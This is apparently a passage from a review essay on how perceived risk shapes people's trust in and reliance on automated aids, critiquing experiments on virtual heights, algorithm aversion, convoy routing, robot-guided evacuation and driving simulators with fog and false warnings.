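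This objection limits what the experiment can show about the benefits of checking. Whether relying less is a mistake is a separate question. The objection does not undermine the finding that people checked more, because they could not have known that the aid was perfect. But they also never saw an error, so the experiment does not show how people at 70 metres would react to one. Hoesterey and Onnasch expect that trust would collapse and perceived risk would jump if the aid failed after a long run of good advice.

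The experimenters told all participants to verify for their own safety, and this advice made more sense at 70 metres than at half a metre. Some of the extra checking at 70 metres may therefore reflect greater obedience to the experimenters. Without that instruction, people might have responded less to height.

Hoesterey and Onnasch excluded 17 of the 82 people who came to the laboratory. Most had technical problems or could not do the task. One met the criterion for a clinical fear of heights, and another stopped after the first exposure to the high ramp. The remaining three never read a gauge, despite the instruction, and the researchers removed them as statistical outliers.

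The last exclusion favours the view that higher stakes reduce reliance, because it removed people who never checked at either height. They relied completely on the aid whatever the danger, so leaving them out makes the average response to danger look larger. If all three used decision automation, as seems likely, the effect of including them can be estimated from the reported statistics. The F value for the interaction would fall from 4.17 to about 3.7, with a p-value of about 0.06. The overall effect of height on checking would remain significant, with F falling from 7.32 to about 6.8.

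Hoesterey and Onnasch's result does not support Chancey's argument that trust affects behaviour in the laboratory only when performance has consequences, although they also interpret it that way. Chancey's argument concerns an interaction between risk and trust, but they found one between risk and the type of automation, and their analysis of checking did not include trust ratings. More checking at the same average trust is a main effect of risk, which could occur whether or not trust predicted checking better at 70 metres.

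In a later dissertation study with the same virtual station, Hösterey (the same researcher, with the German spelling) used mediation models to test whether trust explained the effect of an aid's reliability on people's behaviour. Only one of the trust measures, a single question, mediated the effect, and only under risk. Hösterey concludes that trust measures predict behaviour only when the situation involves risk, and that even then they are a limited substitute for observing behaviour.

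This is evidence for the view that trust guides reliance only when something is at stake. But Hösterey's abstract mentions no direct test of whether the effect differed with and without risk, a weakness shared by the flight-task experiment in which some participants faced a longer session. Chance is also a more plausible explanation when only one of several trust measures gives the result.

### Choosing a person over a better algorithm

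A person who relies less on an aid may only check it, or may refuse it altogether and turn to a human, even one who does worse. Researchers call this refusal algorithm aversion. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) tested whether it becomes more common as the consequences of an error become more serious.

In the experiment, 143 students imagined running a business that provides a service and chose whether an algorithm or a human expert should carry it out. They knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%. They received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded. To determine whether it did, they drew a card from a pack of ten, with seven winning cards if they had chosen the algorithm and six if they had chosen the expert. Choosing the expert therefore cost a student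 40 cents on average.

Each student saw one of six services and rated how serious its consequences could be, from 0 to 10.

| Service | Average seriousness |
|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.42 |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | 7.87 |
| Matching people for dates | 6.33 |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 |

Of the students who saw one of the three most serious services, 49.3% chose the expert, compared with 29.2% of those who saw one of the other three (p = 0.014). Filiz and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they thought people facing serious consequences would think harder and so notice that the algorithm was better.

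The services differ in the harm that imaginary customers might suffer, but the participants' own stakes were always the same, since everyone could win €4. The services also differ in other ways. People are used to computer-generated weather forecasts, while many doubt that a car can drive itself, and a student might not believe the 70% figure for both. When Filiz and colleagues regrouped the services by how widely automation is already in use, the difference in choices was nearly significant (p = 0.056).

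Filiz and colleagues reply that the effect also appears when they ignore the services and look only at how serious each student thought the consequences were. With each extra point of seriousness, the chance of choosing the algorithm fell by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 7.3). But the problem remains, because the ratings depended largely on which service a student saw. Students who saw MRI scans gave high ratings and students who saw weather forecasts gave low ones, so any other difference between scans and forecasts still affects the result. Comparing students who saw the same service but rated its seriousness differently would have been a better test.

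Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, acknowledged this weakness and ran a new experiment in which only the consequences differed. They asked 150 students to imagine running a large company and to take advice on a complex decision from either a management consultant, who was right 60% of the time, or a computer program, which was right 70% of the time. For half of the students, the decision hardly mattered to the company, while for the rest, a wrong decision could destroy it. Students in both groups earned €1 for a successful decision.

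More students chose the consultant when the company's survival was at stake, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.056). Filiz and colleagues call it significant at the looser 10% level. They also report a clearer difference among the 99 of the 150 students who studied business (p = 0.008), and suggest that these students may find such decisions more familiar.

| Students who chose the consultant | Minor consequences | Serious consequences |
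|---|---|---|
| Business students | 6 of 52 (12%) | 17 of 47 (36%) |
| Other students | 7 of 23 (30%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |
| All students | 13 of 75 (17%) | 23 of 75 (31%) |

The other students favoured the program more when the consequences were serious. The numbers are too small to show that the consequences caused this, but the whole effect in the full sample comes from the business students. Although the experiment is a cleaner test than the 2023 one, it gives weaker evidence.

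Other teams' findings are mixed. Filiz and colleagues cite Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, who found that people's distrust of algorithms varied with the kind of decision. They also cite Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, who varied how much harm an algorithm's error did, such as by wrongly denying someone a job or a loan, and found no effect on aversion to algorithms. Neither team paid participants according to their choices or made the algorithm clearly the better option.

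Having their own money at stake may make people more selective about when they follow an aid, rather than less willing to use it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), crowdworkers used an AI's advice to spot fake reviews, and the experimenters used loss aversion to raise the stakes for some of them. People used the advice more appropriately when the stakes were high, whether or not the AI gave explanations. Appropriate use means following good advice and rejecting bad advice, so overall reliance need not have fallen.

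The kind of damage an error can do may matter more than how much is at stake. In *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021) had 43 unpaid participants make 108 choices each between delivery by an automated vehicle and manual delivery. The settings were a warehouse, a city and a hospital, where a robot had to take a liver to the operating room. Participants saw the vehicle's past reliability, which was 60%, 80% or 100%. The manual option always paid 10% more or 10% less than the vehicle's expected profit.

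| What an error could damage | Decisions left to the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Only the vehicle | 64% |
| Other property | 73% |
| People | 36% |
| People and other property | 42% |

Putting other property at risk made participants delegate more, which does not fit a simple rule that higher stakes reduce reliance. In interviews, participants said damage to property was negligible and they took more chances when nothing else was at risk. They also said no sum of money could justify injuring someone.

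Danger to people reduced delegation more when the vehicle had an imperfect record. The averages that Liehner and colleagues report imply that, for vehicles with a record of 60% or 80%, participants delegated about 54% of decisions when nobody could be hurt and 18% when somebody could. For vehicles with a perfect record, the figures were about 97% and 82%.

Most of the reluctance therefore depended on the vehicle's past errors, as we would expect if people mainly wanted to avoid errors. The remaining 15-point drop might come from people who would not leave anyone's safety to a machine, or from people who reasonably doubted that a perfect record would continue.

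## The view that danger turns people towards the machine

A hotel guest opens the door onto a corridor filling with smoke. An illuminated arrow, controlled by the building's fire system, points left, but the guest remembers arriving from the right. On an ordinary evening the guest would trust their memory. With smoke in the corridor, they may decide that the arrow is the safer guide and turn left.

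On this view, most people rely more on an automated aid as danger rises, so risk has a positive effect on reliance for a person of average trust.

Fear can make people doubt their own judgement, or that of the people around them. Danger also takes up attention, leaving less for working out or checking an answer. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes people in an evacuation as tense, confused and pliable, and says they react to a robot without considering how well it performs. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) suggests that people may also follow a machine to share the blame if things go badly.

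Higher stakes might turn people towards the machine even without fear. Suppose a driver thinks they choose the wrong route 20% of the time and that a route planner does so 10% of the time. If a wrong route costs €5, the driver can expect to save 50 cents per trip by following the planner, and may not bother to use it if they enjoy finding the way. If a wrong route costs €100, the expected saving is €10, and the same driver will probably follow the planner. But a driver who thinks the planner is worse than they are has more reason to ignore it as the cost rises.

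If people reason like these drivers, higher stakes strengthen the link between trust and reliance. Average reliance rises only if most people think the aid is better than the alternative, which may be their own judgement or another person's advice, depending on the experiment.

### A convoy at risk of attack

In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2012) studied people who could rely on another person instead of a machine. Their 40 participants chose routes for a military convoy, with a recommendation from a human adviser and information from an automated map. Each participant faced scenarios in which the risk of attack was low, moderate or high.

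Participants followed the adviser less when the risk was higher. Hoff and Bashir read this as a sign that people lean towards automation under risk. But participants reported no difference between their intentions to rely on the adviser and on the map, so their behaviour changed without a stated preference for the machine.

Hoesterey and Onnasch offer an alternative explanation, that participants may simply have preferred evidence to an unexplained opinion. The adviser gave no reasons, and in the high-risk scenario the adviser's route always went against the record of past attacks.

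An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a participant thinks the adviser may know something the map doesn't, and so halves the danger that the map implies for the adviser's route. If the map implies a 2% chance of attack on the adviser's route and 1% on the other, the participant judges the two routes equally dangerous. If the map implies 20% and 4%, the participant compares 10% with 4% and rejects the adviser's route, even though their opinion of advisers and maps is the same in both cases.

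An experimenter could rule this out by making the adviser and the map disagree to the same degree at every level of risk. It would also help to have a person sometimes present the attack record and software sometimes give the unexplained recommendation.

It is also uncertain how many participants turned to the map. Lyons and Stokes measured reliance on the adviser, and say only that the result suggests greater reliance on the map. In a later version of the task, the map showed three routes, one of which neither source recommended. If participants in Lyons and Stokes's study also had that option, some who rejected the adviser may have rejected the map as well.

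### The same task with students and soldiers

Pearson and colleagues gave the later version to 126 students. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a route, using information gathered separately from the map's. The map implicitly favoured a different route, the one with the fewest past bomb sites and the least enemy territory nearby. Students who thought the situation riskier trusted the officer more. This seems to contradict Lyons and Stokes, though the two designs have little in common beyond the task.

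| | Lyons and Stokes | Pearson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 126 students |
| Source of differences in risk | Scenarios with low, moderate or high risk of attack | One scenario, which students rated for risk afterwards |
| Decisions | Several per person | One per person |
| Conflict between human and map | Always present at high risk | Present for every student |
| Main outcome | Reliance on the human | Trust in the human and in the map |
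| Result | Less reliance on the human at high risk | More trust in the human among those who perceived more risk |

Pearson and colleagues criticise the earlier experiment for having few participants and for letting each of them use the adviser repeatedly. A strange recommendation in one scenario could have made the adviser seem inconsistent and lowered trust in the next. Asking each student for a single decision avoided that problem.

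But Pearson and colleagues did not vary the risk, so they cannot show that danger caused the extra trust. A student who found the officer convincing may have concluded that the city was more dangerous. The relation was also modest. With workload and general willingness to trust held constant, a student whose risk rating was one standard deviation higher trusted the officer 0.23 standard deviations more.

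Perceived risk did not significantly predict trust in the map, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because a true association of 0.15 would reach significance a little less than half the time in a sample of this size.

*Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, a companion paper by Pearson, Welk and colleagues on the same students, also analysed which route they chose. Slightly more students followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not significant. Reliance also did not differ significantly with perceived risk or workload, so perceived risk was related to trust but not detectably to reliance. Welk's later dissertation, *To Rely or Deny?* (2017), examined reliance on humans and automation together.

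*Leading the Convoy* compares these students with 29 members of US special operations forces. The soldiers perceived less risk than the students (average ratings of 3.1 and 4.5), and a larger share of them chose the route that neither source recommended (p = 0.011). A smaller share chose the map's route, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

This fits the idea that people who feel less threatened rely more on themselves. However, the soldiers were about twice the students' age and had relevant training. Expertise could have made them both calmer and more confident in their own choice.

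The three accounts give the students' average perceived risk as 3.1, 47.8 and 4.5. The regression coefficients are consistent with 4.5, so the other two figures probably come from other measures.

People in real danger sometimes choose a human over a machine. Pearson and colleagues describe a mid-air collision in 2002 between a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. Automated systems told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. Both descended, because the second pilot instead obeyed an air traffic controller who had ordered a descent.

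### Having less attention to spare

If danger makes people rely on aids by using up their attention, danger should matter most to people who are already busy. Sato and colleagues (2020) varied risk and workload in a flight simulator. Their 40 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target inside a square while monitoring four engine gauges. An alarm helped them monitor the gauges, but 6 of the 20 alarms in each 20-minute block were false.

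The experimenters told half of the participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, though they never carried out the threat. The threat raised average perceived risk from 30 to 44 on a scale from 5 to 60. Every participant completed one block with easier tracking and one with harder tracking, and rated their trust in the alarm during each. The following averages are for trust in the alarm's performance.

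| | Easier tracking | Harder tracking |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Threat of repeating the experiment | 45.2 | 48.5 |

Average trust was 5.7 points higher in the threatened group when tracking was harder, but 1.1 points lower when it was easier. Sato and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 4.6 for this interaction, meaning the data were 4.6 times as likely if the effect of risk depended on tracking difficulty as if it did not. They found weaker evidence of the same pattern for trust in how the alarm works, and no clear effect on trust in its purpose.

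The harder tracking may not have made participants much busier. On a workload scale from 6 to 126, they rated it 51.7 on average, against 49.8 for the easier version. The harder version required larger joystick corrections, which may take little thought. Eye movements suggest some extra demand, because participants looking at the gauges were more likely to look back at the tracking task when it was harder.

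The experiment is also better evidence about trust than about reliance. Sato and colleagues found no clear effect of risk on how quickly or accurately participants responded to alarms, or on where they looked. With only 19 people in each group after two exclusions, most of these comparisons were inconclusive.

In Pearson and colleagues' study, however, students who found the convoy task more demanding trusted the map less, possibly because they had no attention left to judge how good it was. The workload questionnaire was unreliable in this study, since answers to its questions agreed poorly with one another. Pearson and colleagues contrast their result with that of Biros, Daly and Gunsch, who found that people under a higher workload relied on automation more.

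Both findings could be right. A busy person may doubt an aid they have had no time to examine, but use it anyway because they have no time to do the job themselves. If danger worked this way, it would raise average reliance and weaken the link between trust and reliance, so b3 would be negative. If people instead compare themselves with the aid, as the drivers do with the route planner, b3 would be positive. An experiment that measured only average reliance could not distinguish between these two explanations.

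### When the manual option is safer

Participants in Liehner and colleagues' delivery experiment were less likely to choose the automated vehicle when people could be hurt. The manual option never failed, so participants who wanted to avoid injuries had an obvious alternative. The hotel guest has no such alternative, because their own memory may be wrong.

The experiment therefore counts against the claim that danger makes people favour machines because they are machines. It fits the narrower claim that people in danger choose whatever they think is safest, but that claim cannot explain why risk to property increased delegation.

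Participants also received a recommendation from a supposed engineer, a statistical program or an AI system on whether to automate each delivery. They rated how far they had followed each adviser, and the average ratings were 49%, 50% and 49% respectively. Each rating followed a set of decisions that mixed all four levels of risk, so the ratings could not show a preference that appeared only when people were in danger.

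### Following a robot through smoke

Evidence for this view comes from a staged fire in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, but did so badly for half of them. In some cases, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the robot stopped moving and a researcher said it had broken down.

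The researchers then closed the door and filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot with its emergency sign lit. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building, although a nearby doorway had exit signs.

All 26 participants in the analysis followed the robot, including those who had just seen it perform badly. Ubergizmo (2016) reported that 30 people took part. The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and two others stayed in the room. Counting the two who stayed, 26 of 28 people (93%) followed the robot.

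In further exploratory tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most participants still did not leave by the safe way they had come in. According to the Christian Science Monitor, however, people followed the robot less often when it made errors during the emergency itself.

The experiment was small, but it is good evidence that most people in this situation would follow a robot that had just failed. If only 79% of such people would do so, the chance of seeing 13 out of 13 follow would be about 5%. It is much less certain that they followed because of the danger, since no participant met the same robot giving the same directions without smoke or an alarm. Students who had signed up for a robot experiment might have followed it without any sign of danger.

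In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, according to a release from the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI). Robinette likewise found a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a navigation task. Ullrich and colleagues take the contrast with the emergency study as a sign that feeling in danger may increase overtrust. The researchers who ran that study suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency.

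However, the simulations differed from the staged fire in ways other than danger. In the fire, participants were in a real building with a real robot, and some may have felt that walking away would be rude. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the researchers considered politeness as an explanation, along with the participants' youth and the possibility that they thought following the robot was part of the experiment. The researchers also considered that participants might not have felt in danger, in which case perceived risk could not explain their behaviour.

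To isolate the effect of danger, an experimenter would need to randomly assign some people to an unthreatening version, such as an announced drill with the same robot and the same misleading directions. The drill would also need smoke, because besides frightening people, smoke hides exits and makes the robot's directions harder to check.

The staged fire also cannot show whether risk changes the link between trust and reliance. Robinette and colleagues inferred "overtrust" because people followed the robot. But a person can follow a machine they distrust, just as someone who doubts a smoke alarm may sensibly leave the building because leaving takes so little effort. And since everyone followed the robot, trust scores could not have predicted who would.

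Ullrich and colleagues' own experiment has the same gap. They asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between an enjoyable outing and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. They checked less and less as the robot kept working. In the fourth week it failed three days in a row, and the cat died if they had not checked. People became complacent even with an imaginary pet's life at stake. But the stakes were high throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether higher stakes made them more or less complacent.

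Later evacuation studies have built on the staged fire experiment more than they have repeated it. For *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues filmed 14 people during a physical evacuation with a robot, but used the videos to build models that predict how evacuees move. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a move to virtual reality, made partly because a realistic emergency is hard to stage in person.

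Several later experiments added other people to the scenario. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated emergency in which the robot's directions differed from the movement of an animated crowd. Participants were more likely to follow the robot if it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) notes that the same group's simulations also showed that people often follow the crowd despite the robot's suggestions.

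Wagner, who worked on the staged fire, knew of only one test of a physical evacuation robot by another team. About 12% of evacuees followed that robot, compared with 93% of participants in the staged fire. The tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one cause, but people evacuating in a group can follow one another, whereas each participant in the staged fire faced the robot alone.

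## The view that the source of the risk decides the effect

Mistakes by a collision warning and fog on the road both make a drive riskier, and experimenters have used both to create "high risk". Only the mistakes are evidence against the warning. Fog mainly makes it harder for the driver to see, which is a reason to rely on the warning more.

Suppose a driver misses 1 obstacle in 100 on a clear road and 10 in 100 in fog, while an automated warning misses 3 in 100 in both conditions. A driver who could use only one would miss fewer obstacles by using their eyes on the clear road and the warning in fog. If the warning missed 15 in 100 instead, the driver's eyes would be better in both conditions. An experimenter who called both the fog and the worse warning "higher risk" could therefore find that risk raises reliance in a study that adds fog and lowers it in a study that makes the warning worse.

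In *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) argued that internal risk, which comes from the aid, lowers trust. They expected external risk, which comes from the surroundings, to raise both trust and reliance, because people who feel vulnerable look for something to depend on.

The distinction between risks that come from the aid and external risks cannot explain all the disagreement between experiments. The $40 penalty, the 70-metre ramp and the convoy's risk of attack were all external, yet the first two made people intervene or check more, while the third seemed to make them favour the map. To find out whether the source matters at all, an experimenter has to vary both kinds of risk in the same task.

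### Fog and false warnings in a driving simulator

Researchers at the University of Michigan did this. Petersen and colleagues describe the method, and *How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver behavior* (Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports the final results from 37 drivers.

The simulated car kept its lane and speed automatically. Ten times per drive it approached a stopped vehicle. About eight seconds before the car reached it, a voice said "stopped vehicle ahead" and then, depending on which lane the vehicle was in, either told the driver to take control or said that no action was needed. The car could not steer around an obstacle. If the driver did nothing, it made an emergency stop.

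Meanwhile, the drivers searched a touchscreen for a Q among many Os. They earned a point for each Q they found and lost 25 for each collision or emergency stop. The best performers won a cash bonus, so drivers had a reason to watch both the screen and the road.

Each participant completed four drives of about ten minutes, one for each combination of reliable or unreliable warnings and clear air or fog. The reliable warnings were always right and the unreliable ones were right 70% of the time. All the errors were false alarms, which the researchers placed at the second, third and fifth encounters because early failures damage trust more than later ones. Fog cut visibility from about 300 metres to 150, so drivers could see a stopped vehicle 7 seconds before reaching it instead of 14.

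After each drive, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. The researchers also recorded search scores and eye movements. *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust* (Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2019) defines the group's measure of monitoring as the time a driver spends looking at the driving scene divided by the time spent looking elsewhere.

In 2018, Petersen and colleagues published only preliminary trust scores, from the 27 drivers who filled in the questionnaires online. Average trust was lower with unreliable warnings and hardly changed with fog. The researchers reported no significance tests, and the scores could not show whether risk changed the link between trust and behaviour.

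The 2021 analysis tested that link directly, for both kinds of risk and for two behaviours.

| | Unreliable warnings | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust | Lower | No significant change |
| Tendency of trusting drivers to score better on the search | Weaker | No significant change |
| Tendency of trusting drivers to monitor the road less | No significant change | Weaker |

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues also found that trust grew over time when the system was reliable.

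### Both kinds of risk weakened the influence of trust

A higher search score and less monitoring both indicate more reliance. So wherever Azevedo-Sa and colleagues found moderation, risk weakened the relationship between trust and reliance. In the moderation equation, b3 was negative for unreliable warnings when the search score measured reliance, and for fog when low monitoring measured it.

This result counts against the view that trust guides reliance only when something is at stake, because that view requires a positive b3. The source of the risk seemed to determine whether trust fell and which behaviour changed, but the direction of moderation was the same for both kinds of risk.

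Unreliable warnings significantly weakened the link between trust and search score and fog did not, but this does not show that the two effects differ. As with the two risk groups in the flight task, only a direct comparison could establish that, and with 37 drivers it would be imprecise.

Fog could have weakened the link between trust and monitoring in two ways. Trusting drivers may have watched the road more because fog felt dangerous, or distrustful drivers may have watched it less because there was little to see. On the clear road, a driver who looked up could spot a stopped vehicle about six seconds before the warning. In fog, the vehicle appeared at about the same time as the warning, so looking up early didn't help. These invented figures give the share of time spent watching the road.

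| | Clear road | Fog, if trusting drivers watch more | Fog, if distrustful drivers watch less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| High trust | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| Difference | 20 points | 5 points | 5 points |

Average monitoring rises when danger makes people who trust the aid more careful. It falls when fog makes one way of checking less useful, whether or not anyone feels in danger. The link between trust and reliance weakens equally in both cases.

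The fog was also a mild threat. The warnings never missed a vehicle, so a driver who responded to every one was about as safe in fog as in clear air. Drivers lost 25 points for an emergency stop in both conditions. They did not know the warnings would never miss a vehicle, but nothing that happened on the foggy drives gave them a reason to worry.

### Unreliable warnings change more than risk

If drivers trust a warning system less when it is right only 70% of the time, they may be judging its quality correctly, in which case risk adds nothing to the explanation. False alarms mostly wasted drivers' time on the search and did not obviously make a crash more likely.

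The interruptions caused by false alarms could also explain the moderation result. Suppose each point of trust leads drivers to spend 5 percentage points more of their time on the search, whether or not the warnings are reliable. With reliable warnings, drivers find 2 Qs for each extra percentage point. With unreliable warnings they find only 1, because those who obey false alarms keep interrupting their search. Each point of trust then adds 10 Qs when warnings are reliable and 5 when they are unreliable, although trust affects reliance equally in both conditions.

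The eye movements fit this explanation. If unreliable warnings had weakened the effect of trust on drivers' behavior, they should also have weakened the tendency of trusting drivers to monitor less. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues found no significant change in that tendency, but a sample this small could have missed one.

Reliance can be measured with a side task because drivers who distrust the automation keep watching the road and so do worse at anything else (Petersen, 2019). But the side-task score also reflects how quickly a driver spots a Q, and two of the five questions on the trust questionnaire mentioned whether the automation enabled "safe multi-tasking". A driver who had just found a lot of Qs had reason to give a high rating, so some of the link between trust and score may come from the wording of those questions.

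Taking over from the car would be more direct evidence of low reliance. In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (2022), drivers' braking was an effective sign of high perceived risk and low trust when other vehicles merged or braked. In the Michigan task, drivers sometimes had to take over, so only needless takeovers would count as evidence of low reliance, such as braking after hearing that no action was needed.

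An experimenter could also make it riskier to depend on the warning without making the warning less accurate. The system could miss one vehicle in ten on every drive, with a penalty of 5 points per miss on some drives and 100 on others. If trust still fell on the drives with the larger penalty, lower accuracy could not explain the drop.

### Roads that make the aid worse

In the Michigan simulator, fog impaired the driver's view but not the car's sensors. Real fog can impair both. For this reason, *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) made the automation in its simulator experiment less reliable in poor visibility. Its fully reliable drives took place only in sunshine, and its 60% reliable drives only in fog and snow. Drivers who know that cameras work poorly in fog could reasonably treat fog as evidence that the aid is less reliable, and external risk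 would then lower trust after all.

Evidence from real roads suggests that surroundings can change reliance without changing trust. *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* describes drivers using systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. They used the support comfortably on curvy motorways and congested highways, but less in unstable traffic and on roundabouts. Driving conditions did not affect their trust in the automation. Lower average reliance at the same level of trust fits the view that higher stakes make people rely less. But roundabouts are hard for lane-keeping systems, so drivers may have thought the automation was good in general but unsuited to roundabouts.

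*Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) reports a simulator experiment in which automation errors changed trust, but trust did not differ significantly between the high-risk and low-risk conditions. Drivers did look more widely around the scene when risk was high. As in the fog result, the surroundings had a clearer effect on where people looked than on what they thought of the aid.

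The results of another Michigan experiment seem to conflict with this. In *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust* (2020), Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues had 80 people drive on a straight road and a curvy one while searching for Qs. Over 12 events, the system made no errors, four false alarms, four misses, or two of each, depending on the group. Drivers perceived more risk on the curvy road, and those who perceived more risk trusted the system less. The researchers concluded that risk from the environment undermines trust.

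The tests do not fully support that conclusion. Some drivers had a system that missed obstacles, and misses lowered trust more than false alarms did. A miss could easily make a drive feel riskier too, which would produce a negative correlation between perceived risk and trust even if curves had no effect on trust. Comparing trust on the two roads would have avoided this problem, but the paper reports no such comparison.

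Its abstract also states that errors harmed trust more on risky roads, but the paper reports no test of that difference. In their plan for the experiment, Zhao and colleagues had predicted the reverse. They expected errors to reduce trust more on the straight road, because drivers would expect more of the system on an easy road and forgive its mistakes on a hard one. They also noted that Chancey's alarm experiment had found no significant interaction between risk and type of error. Both predictions are plausible, but the published results do not support either one.

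### The risk of a situation and the risk of depending on the aid

Internal and external risk are defined by where a danger comes from. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker instead distinguish two kinds of perceived risk. Perceived situational risk is how dangerous the situation seems, and perceived relational risk is how dangerous it seems to depend on a particular aid. A driver in fog may think the road is very dangerous but the warning is quite safe to depend on.

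The two pairs of terms do not always correspond. For example, an external danger raises perceived relational risk if a driver thinks fog blinds the sensor. Perceived relational risk can also be low even though internal risk is high, as when a driver hasn't noticed that half the warnings are false.

Stuck and colleagues conclude from the few studies available that perceived situational risk affects what people do with automation, and that perceived relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust. Their model also includes risk-taking propensity, a person's general readiness to take chances. This matters when comparing people, because two drivers can agree about how dangerous a road is but differ in how much danger they accept.

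The strong relationship between relational risk and trust is less informative than it looks, because asking people how dangerous it is to depend on an aid partly measures how much they distrust it. Situational risk is easier to separate from trust, since a person can judge how dangerous a foggy road is without having any opinion about the aid.

*No Risk No Trust* (2019) applied the same distinction to highly automated driving in two studies. In the first, people assessed nine driving scenarios, and their judgements of risk depended on the type of traffic and whether other vehicles behaved abnormally. The second study varied how risky the driving situation was and what participants heard beforehand about the automation's reliability. Participants reported the most trust and the least relational risk when the situation was low in risk and they had heard that the system was highly reliable.

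If the situation itself contributed to that result, danger on the road makes people think worse of the aid, and the division in the Michigan results does not hold. But the finding that one combination came out best is weak evidence for the effect of each part. Even if only the reliability information mattered, one of the two situations would still have come out slightly ahead by chance. The finding also concerns how much people trust the aid, not how strongly trust predicts reliance.

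The distinction between situational and relational risk might explain some conflicting results that the distinction between internal and external risk cannot. At 70 metres, a wrong diagnosis from the aid would have sent the participant over the edge with the ramp, so height made it more dangerous to depend on the aid. In the smoke-filled hallway, participants may have felt that the danger lay in finding the way out alone. Both dangers were external, yet they could have had opposite effects on perceived relational risk. To test this, the experimenters would have needed to ask participants how dangerous the situation felt and, separately, how dangerous it felt to follow the machine.

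### What people hear about an aid and what they see it do

A later driving study also found that the aid's performance matters more than what the researchers call risk perception. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people two recorded rides in real automated cars. In one ride, the car drove smoothly. In the other, the car could not get through a construction zone, received wrong guidance from a remote support team and failed to explain the problem clearly.

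Beforehand, some participants learned that automated cars had 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. Others learned that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, and a control group received no information about risk. The information had a large effect on trust, accounting for about 43% of the variation measured just afterward.

The effect had largely disappeared once people watched the rides. The car's errors lowered average trust from about 5.2 to 3.4 on a seven-point scale and raised perceived risk from about 3.8 to 5.2. The information had no significant effect on trust or perceived risk. However, the model for trust controlled for the trust people reported just after receiving the information, which could hide any lasting effect that worked through that earlier trust. The raw averages suggest such an effect was small, since people who heard the alarming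 figures ended up only about a quarter of a point less trusting than those who heard the reassuring ones.

Avetisyan and colleagues' finding that risk perception did not predict trust refers to the information people received, not to how risky a ride felt. Felt risk rose sharply in the same ride in which trust fell, and the trust questionnaire itself included an item on risk. The study also does not compare internal with external risk, because both the accident figures and the errors concerned the automated car.

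Participants also rated 19 emotions after each ride. Feelings of confidence accounted for about 47% of the effect of errors on trust, anxiety for 18% and hostility for 11%. Avetisyan and colleagues estimated these shares in separate models, so they may overlap and should not be added together. Confidence may have the largest share partly because its score included how "confident" and "secure" people felt, which are close in meaning to trust and were rated at the same time.

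The study tests how information, errors and emotions affect trust. It cannot test how trust affects reliance, because the participants watched a recording and could not take over from the car.

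## What laboratory risk measures, and which way the influence runs

Experimenters have created "high risk" by describing attacks on a convoy, threatening to keep participants late, putting $40 at stake and raising a virtual ramp to 70 metres. They stood to lose very different things, so some of the disagreement between the four views may come from the methods rather than from how people treat machines. The figures below come from Sato and colleagues' alarm experiment, the air-defence task and the ramp experiment.

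| How experimenters raised risk | What participants could really lose | Evidence that perceived risk changed | Length of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | Nothing | Ratings, in some studies | From one decision to 108 |
| Threat of a longer session | Unpaid time | Average rating of 44 with the threat and 30 without, on a scale from 5 to 60 | 40 minutes |
| Loss of money | $10 or $40 of a $50 gift | None reported | 7 minutes |
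| Virtual height | Nothing, though they could feel themselves fall | Higher ratings at 70 metres on two measures | 16 trials at each height |

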